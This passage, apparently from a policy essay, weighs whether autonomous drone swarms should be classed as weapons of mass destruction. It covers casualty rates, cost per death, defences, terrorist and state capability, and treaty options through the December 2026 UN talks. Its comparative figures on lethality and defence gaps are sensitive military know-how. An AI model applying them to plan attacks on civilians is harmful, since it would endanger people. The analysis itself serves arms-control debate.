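The war also shows how much deaths per arrival can vary. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 long-range attack drones and decoys stopped that month. Russian strikes of all kinds killed 534 civilians in the same month, according to h.ua. Even if long-range drones had caused all those deaths, that would be one death for every 13 drones stopped, and fewer per drone launched, since Russia launched more than Ukraine stopped. The figure is low partly because Russia sends most of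 these drones against energy, transport and other infrastructure. An attacker who targeted crowds could kill many more people per drone, so the Ukrainian figures are not an upper limit.

As for Scharre's other assumptions, governments do now mass-produce lethal drones, though mainly to fight armies and damage infrastructure. A war between two states with large arms industries is little evidence of what terrorists can do.

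### Swarms in the usual roles of WMD

A weapon that can kill thousands may still be of limited use to a state. Kallenborn considers four roles for WMD: causing mass casualties, deterring enemies, assassinating people and keeping an enemy out of an area. He judges swarms by how much harm they can do, what defences exist against them, how stealthy they are and how long they can remain a threat.

Kallenborn rates swarms highest for mass casualties, because infantry rarely have much air defence of their own and civilians have almost none. Swarms are less certain to succeed against better-defended targets. Kallenborn cites a model by Loc Pham of an attack on a US destroyer, in which eight drones were enough to overwhelm the ship's current defences and would probably score four hits. Jamming equipment that already existed could have cut the number of hits significantly. The drones in the model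 did not communicate, so it covers massed drones rather than a true swarm, and four hits on a warship would be a military loss, not a massacre. Still, the model suggests that even a small attack can get through sophisticated defences.

A threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work. Kallenborn thinks nuclear weapons will remain much more reliable deterrents than swarms, because ordinary weapons, jamming and cyberattacks can all defeat a swarm. A state that threatens to use one therefore cannot be sure how much of it will arrive. Kallenborn does see some advantages for swarms over other WMD, since a swarm would do its damage faster than a disease, depend less on the weather than a chemical agent, and let a state choose the size of its attack.

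Assassins usually want secrecy, and a large swarm is noisy and conspicuous. The target may see it coming, and any drones that fall could reveal who sent them. One drone would often work better, although an attacker who wants publicity may not mind being identified. Using a swarm to keep an enemy out of an area is difficult because small drones have short battery lives, bad weather can ground them, and any recharging station becomes a target. Kallenborn therefore thinks swarms could do this only in some circumstances.

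### Does the threat need new technology?

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, makes the most forceful recent case that swarms will become WMD. He argues that armies still use human pilots mainly because software cannot reliably tell friend from enemy on a battlefield full of camouflage and decoys. Someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately does not need that ability. Drones can already navigate and track people, so he thinks ethics and the lack of a military reason to build such weapons are bigger obstacles than any fundamental engineering problem.

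Choussat is more cautious in his conclusion than in his general thesis. He says the technology is "already—or very nearly—ready", but admits that the parts still need integrating. Turning working parts into a working weapon is a separate task, and a harder one when the weapon must operate by the thousand.

Choussat also disagrees with Kallenborn about deterrence. He thinks a swarm could besiege a city without affecting the surrounding region, which would make it a more controllable threat than chemical or biological weapons and attractive to a weak state without nuclear arms. Kallenborn mostly compares swarms with nuclear weapons, which is a higher standard. Both could be right, since a weapon too unreliable to replace a nuclear arsenal might still frighten a country whose cities have no defences.

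Choussat's argument is weakest on defences, although most cities are poorly defended against drones for now. He accepts that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, but says drones have still been decisive because they are so cheap. He expects a larger share to arrive as autonomy makes jamming less effective. Barriers and microwave weapons can protect particular places but would be hard to extend across a city.

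Recent American tests give reasons for both hope and doubt about stopping a swarm. *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) describes a demonstration in New Mexico in June at which a microwave weapon brought down all 12 drones in a swarm. Such weapons could make defence cheaper, since the missiles that the United States has traditionally used are often much more expensive than the drones. Those missiles are also in short supply. But the test involved far fewer than 10,000 drones, and the Pentagon has so far chosen only five bases for a pilot programme. Identifying the target is also difficult. In February, US border officials fired a laser in Texas at what may have been a party balloon, and two weeks later the military shot down a drone that belonged to the border agency. Such mistakes would be more serious over a crowded city.

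### Who could mount such an attack?

Terrorists are clearly interested in drones. According to Kallenborn, Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* warned that an autonomous swarm aimed at a crowd would be nearly impossible to defend against, but said non-state groups had used massed drones only sparingly. Kallenborn expects only states with advanced militaries to build sophisticated swarms in the near term, because the work takes industry and organisation.

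Aguirre's position is closer to Scharre's than their earlier dispute suggests. In a discussion of his article, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic objected that no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines. Aguirre agreed that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, small states that make or buy such weapons are by far the greater risk. He added that weapons sold to states can later end up with others. A reader replying to Choussat, under the heading *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, argued that a small group bent on killing has simpler means available. The reader thought drones more useful for assassination, which fits Kallenborn's view of single drones better than his view of swarms.

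States face fewer obstacles, but they also have alternatives. Aguirre estimates that small autonomous drones could cost $100 each. He doubles that to cover delivery and assumes that half of them succeed, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The result depends heavily on his assumptions. If each drone costs $500, which is Choussat's figure for today's cheap attack drones, and only one in ten succeeds, the same calculation gives $10,000 per death, or $1 billion for 100,000 deaths.

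In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compare Aguirre's estimate with the cost of nuclear weapons such as the US B61 bomb (about $4.9 million) and the Minuteman III missile with its warheads (about $48.5 million). They conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most existing WMD, but that a state might still choose them because the parts are easier to get than nuclear material.

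### From a city to a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths within a few years, across several regions of the world, which is a much higher threshold than the one for a WMD. They doubt that swarms will reach it soon, because of the cost, the number of drones required and the difficulty of delivering them.

The war in Ukraine has weakened their argument about production. They relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, but Russia launched more than three times as many long-range drones in November 2026 alone. Ukraine's defence ministry also reports that Ukraine stopped more than 43,000 smaller battlefield drones in October. The forecast probably covered larger and more expensive aircraft, but it is no longer a useful guide to how many drones a state can make.

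At most 18% of the drones in Ukraine arrived in November. At that rate, if each drone that arrived killed one person, killing a million people would still take more than five million drones, roughly the number of consumer drones sold worldwide in 2020. Someone would also have to get them to several parts of the world, and cheap manufacturing does not solve that problem.

Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, identifies four conditions under which swarms could cause a global catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, and defences would have to lag behind them. Military powers would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would have to arrive late compared with simpler AI and cheap manufacturing. He puts the chance of human extinction through swarms at about 1% and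 thinks they are much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war. Today's $500 drones are far above his price threshold, but a swarm could kill enough people in one city to count as a WMD even if all four conditions were far from met.

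## What the label would change in arms control

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 cover armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) if the swarms are weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Both treaties restrict nuclear weapons and other WMD, but neither defines WMD. Kallenborn treats this coverage as the main legal consequence of his argument.

### Two treaties for places without civilians

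The Outer Space Treaty bans states from placing WMD in orbit, on the moon or anywhere else in space. The Seabed Treaty bans them from placing WMD on or under the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Neither restricts a swarm that flies over land or moves through the water without resting on the bottom. Labeling swarms WMD would not change the law on sending one against a city, the use Kallenborn and Russell mostly fear.

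The two treaties also apply where the moral case for the label is weakest, since nobody lives on the moon or the seabed. Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute gives a different reason for the restriction, which is that keeping AFADS off the seabed could reduce the danger to sea-based nuclear forces. That would be a benefit, but states could agree to protect one another's submarines without calling AFADS a WMD.

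Kallenborn's study also cites START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty, which extended the restriction on WMD in space to systems that put them into a fraction of an orbit. START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, could not be extended beyond February 2026.

The main treaties controlling WMD, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, name the weapons they cover, so they would not extend to swarms even if every government agreed that swarms were WMD. Viveros Álvarez lists these treaties to show that the category has led to binding agreements before. They are precedents for a treaty on swarms, but states would still have to negotiate one.

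Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that AFADS fall under the existing WMD treaties. That declaration could commit the United States but not the other parties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice helps settle what a treaty means if it shows that they agree on the meaning. Many governments would therefore have to make similar statements or accept the American one, and an objection from Russia or China would leave the meaning in dispute.

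US prosecutors hardly need the new label, because the federal law against using WMD, section 2332a of the criminal code, already covers bombs, grenades and mines. They used it against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev for the homemade bombs that killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. Nobody reads the treaties that broadly, because nearly every army would then possess WMD.

### Stigma and the swarm score

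Viveros Álvarez concedes that the label might bring no immediate restriction, but she expects its stigma to deter states from using swarms. Stigma has some effect, and a declaration is easy to make. Stigma works best, though, on governments that care about their reputation, and those are the least likely to attack civilians with a swarm. Syria's government used chemical weapons despite a much older and stronger taboo against them.

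A declaration would also need a size threshold. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" that combines the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions. He compares it to the firepower scores in war games, which combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. If a score multiplied the number of drones by a lethality rating, 1,000 drones rated 1 and 200 drones rated 5 would both score 1,000.

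Kallenborn deliberately leaves the enemy's defences out of the score so that states can compare one swarm with another. The score therefore cannot be used to predict deaths, but states can set a legal limit without that prediction. They limited missiles in Cold War treaties without forecasting how many people each missile would kill.

Deciding what to count would be harder for swarms than for missiles, because a missile is a single object and a swarm is a group of drones that share information and an objective. A state could keep two swarms just below a size limit and link them with software on the day of an attack. A limit on a country's total stock of armed drones would close that loophole, but it would also cover drones that people fly one at a time, which armies now use in enormous numbers.

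### Terrorists, agencies and intervention

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The resolution already covers uncrewed systems specially designed to deliver those weapons. Kallenborn suggests extending it to complete armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS), and to software that lets drones collaborate or weapons choose their own targets.

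Extending Resolution 1540 is the most promising of his proposals, despite doubts that terrorists could mount a large swarm attack soon. The resolution binds all UN members, so an extension would not need each state's signature. It would also let governments keep their own swarms, which might make it acceptable to states that reject limits on themselves. But it would need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

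Kallenborn also asks whether agencies that counter WMD should take on AFADS. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency develops ways to detect and respond to WMD, and the Department of Homeland Security has an office for countering them at home. Only some of their work would apply to swarms, such as tracing illicit purchases by a group assembling one. A government can add swarms to an agency's responsibilities without deciding what counts as a WMD.

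He calls only for a debate about military intervention. In the Modern War Institute article, he suggests that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify intervention, while a two-drone attack on a military base during a war probably would not. He doubts that anyone could set an exact threshold, and he wants governments to consider sanctions too.

The case for intervening in these examples depends on the scale of the attack and its victims, and autonomy adds little to either. The case would be just as strong if 10,000 drones under human control killed the same civilians. A special rule for AFADS could slow a response, because the attacker could claim that a person had approved the targets. The WMD label also doesn't determine how governments respond. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 that chemical weapons were a "red line" but did not intervene when Syria used them, whereas President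 Trump ordered strikes in 2018 after further chemical attacks.

### Inspecting software

Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for traces of nerve agent, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval before it fires. Two swarms could have identical aircraft and weapons, and only the one with fully autonomous software would be a WMD under Kallenborn's definition. A state could also show inspectors software that requires approval and replace it after they left.

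Kallenborn acknowledges that full autonomy "exists primarily in code" and proposes using swarm size as indirect evidence of it. Researchers could estimate how many armed drones a swarm can have before human control becomes virtually impossible, and inspectors could then treat any larger swarm as autonomous. But the estimate would depend on what counts as control. One person can release thousands of drones with a single command, and if that person has also chosen every target, the swarm is not fully autonomous, regardless of its size.

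Counting drones would misclassify some large swarms that people control as WMD. It would also miss small autonomous swarms, but that matters less because they could not cause mass casualties. States could avoid misclassification by limiting all large armed swarms, whether people or software choose the targets. Inspectors would no longer need to examine the code, but the rule would cover weapons that Kallenborn says are not WMD.

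He also suggests examining drones that defenders bring down. This could show whether the software could choose targets, if it survived the crash and the attacker had not encrypted it. It might not show which mode the drone was using, which UN investigators could not establish for the Kargu-2 in Libya. The evidence would also come only after an attack, too late to prevent the deployment, though it might help assign blame.

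Other measures would help states that want to prove their restraint, but would not catch a state determined to cheat. These states could build control systems that require operators to identify themselves, keep the authorisation to fire on a separate system, and share methods for safe operation.

A treaty can be useful even if compliance is hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, yet it has helped make biological weapons unacceptable. It also shows that members can cheat, since the Soviet Union joined and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. An agreement on AFADS could similarly establish a norm, but a country that feared a swarm attack would still need defences.

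### Civilian parts and export controls

The parts and software for a swarm have many peaceful uses. Kallenborn reports that 95 countries had military drones by 2020 and that ordinary shops sold basic civilian ones. Intel, the chip maker, flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 drones at once in 2018. The US Naval Postgraduate School used ArduPilot, which is free open-source software, for tests in which two groups of 50 drones flew against each other.

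His proposed restriction on software that lets drones collaborate would therefore be hard to enforce through export controls. The same methods can coordinate drones that inspect crops or search for missing people, and governments cannot recall code that thousands of people have already copied. The main agreement on drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime, concentrates on missiles and aircraft that can fly at least 300 kilometres, which most small drones cannot.

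Controls on complete weapons are more practical. A government can license sales of armed swarms much as it licenses missile sales, and can require manufacturers to report unusually large orders. These controls could make it harder for a smaller state or a terrorist group that cannot build a swarm to buy one, but they would not stop a state with its own drone industry.

### Restrict, ban or use the law that exists

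Kallenborn would restrict the riskiest lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), including AFADS, rather than ban them broadly. Armed forces already rely on some autonomous weapons for defence, such as the Patriot air defence system and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A narrow agreement would still allow these, so states might accept it more readily. But negotiators would have to agree on which weapons are dangerous enough to restrict and find a way to identify them.

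Russell favours a ban on weapons that select targets without a human decision. If one person can kill thousands because these weapons don't need people to select targets, then requiring human decisions removes the cause of the danger. Negotiators would not need a swarm score or a definition of WMD, but they would still need to define human control. They would also have more to verify, because the rule would apply to single weapons as well as to swarms.

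As a fallback, Russell has suggested a minimum size for autonomous weapons. His model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They regarded an exploding bullet as needless cruelty to an individual soldier, but kept heavier shells for their artillery. A modern version would prohibit small autonomous weapons, the kind an attacker could most easily use in the hundreds of thousands, and allow larger ones designed to attack tanks or ships.

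The size rule would be easier to verify than the WMD label, because inspectors can weigh a drone but cannot tell its intended use from its casing. The rule would cover the palm-sized drones in *Slaughterbots* but not Kallenborn's hypothetical swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, although such drones cost more and are easier for defenders to detect. It would also need criteria for how a drone is armed and programmed, or it would prohibit harmless consumer models.

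Others would rely on the existing law of war, which already prohibits attacks that an army cannot direct at a military target and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. On this view, it is already illegal to use a swarm in a city if it cannot tell civilians from military targets, and a ban could rule out a future weapon that spares civilians better than soldiers do.

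Viveros Álvarez uses the same law to argue for new rules. She contends that a large swarm would never pass a weapons review, because software is unpredictable and one drone's mistake could spread to the rest. If she is right, the WMD label would add stigma to something already unlawful. But she also identifies gaps in the law. No court can hold a machine responsible, and the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, does not make using WMD a war crime in itself. Its clause on inherently indiscriminate weapons depends on a list that states have never agreed on. States also review their own weapons, usually in private, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.

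Her legal case for classifying swarms as WMD is weaker. She draws on two dissenting opinions at the International Court of Justice, which do not bind states. In one, from 1996, Judge Shahabuddeen emphasised that a single use of a nuclear weapon can "kill millions", a standard no existing swarm comes close to meeting. She also argues that the use of any WMD would meet the contextual requirements for crimes against humanity. Those crimes require an attack directed against civilians, which the type of weapon alone cannot establish.

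### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No treaty names drone swarms as WMD, and no government appears to have adopted Kallenborn's classification. Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric called for legally binding rules in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

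The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a CCW expert group agreed on a text in early September. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

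*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

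The final agreement calls for states to develop an instrument by 2028 but does not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), while campaigners called the mandate watered down. The outcome is bad for supporters of a broad ban, but it does not show that a narrower agreement would succeed. Russia rejected any mention of prohibitions, and a rule on AFADS would also be a prohibition or restriction.

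The UN General Assembly has no such veto, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind states. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against its 2024 resolution on LAWS, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support, apparently for the 2026 committee vote.

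American policy on military AI has moved away from international rules. The United States supported a separate UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation objected that the resolution could lead towards global governance.

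Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European states near Russia have recently left it. A treaty on AFADS without the leading military powers could strengthen the norm against such weapons, but the countries best able to build them would still be free to do so.

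The Pentagon's own rules do not fill the gap, because an AFADS could be lawful under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, if officials approved it. The January 2023 revision requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need. Kallenborn went too far when he wrote in 2020 that the directive effectively disallowed AFADS, though he also warned that the policy was vague and easy to change.
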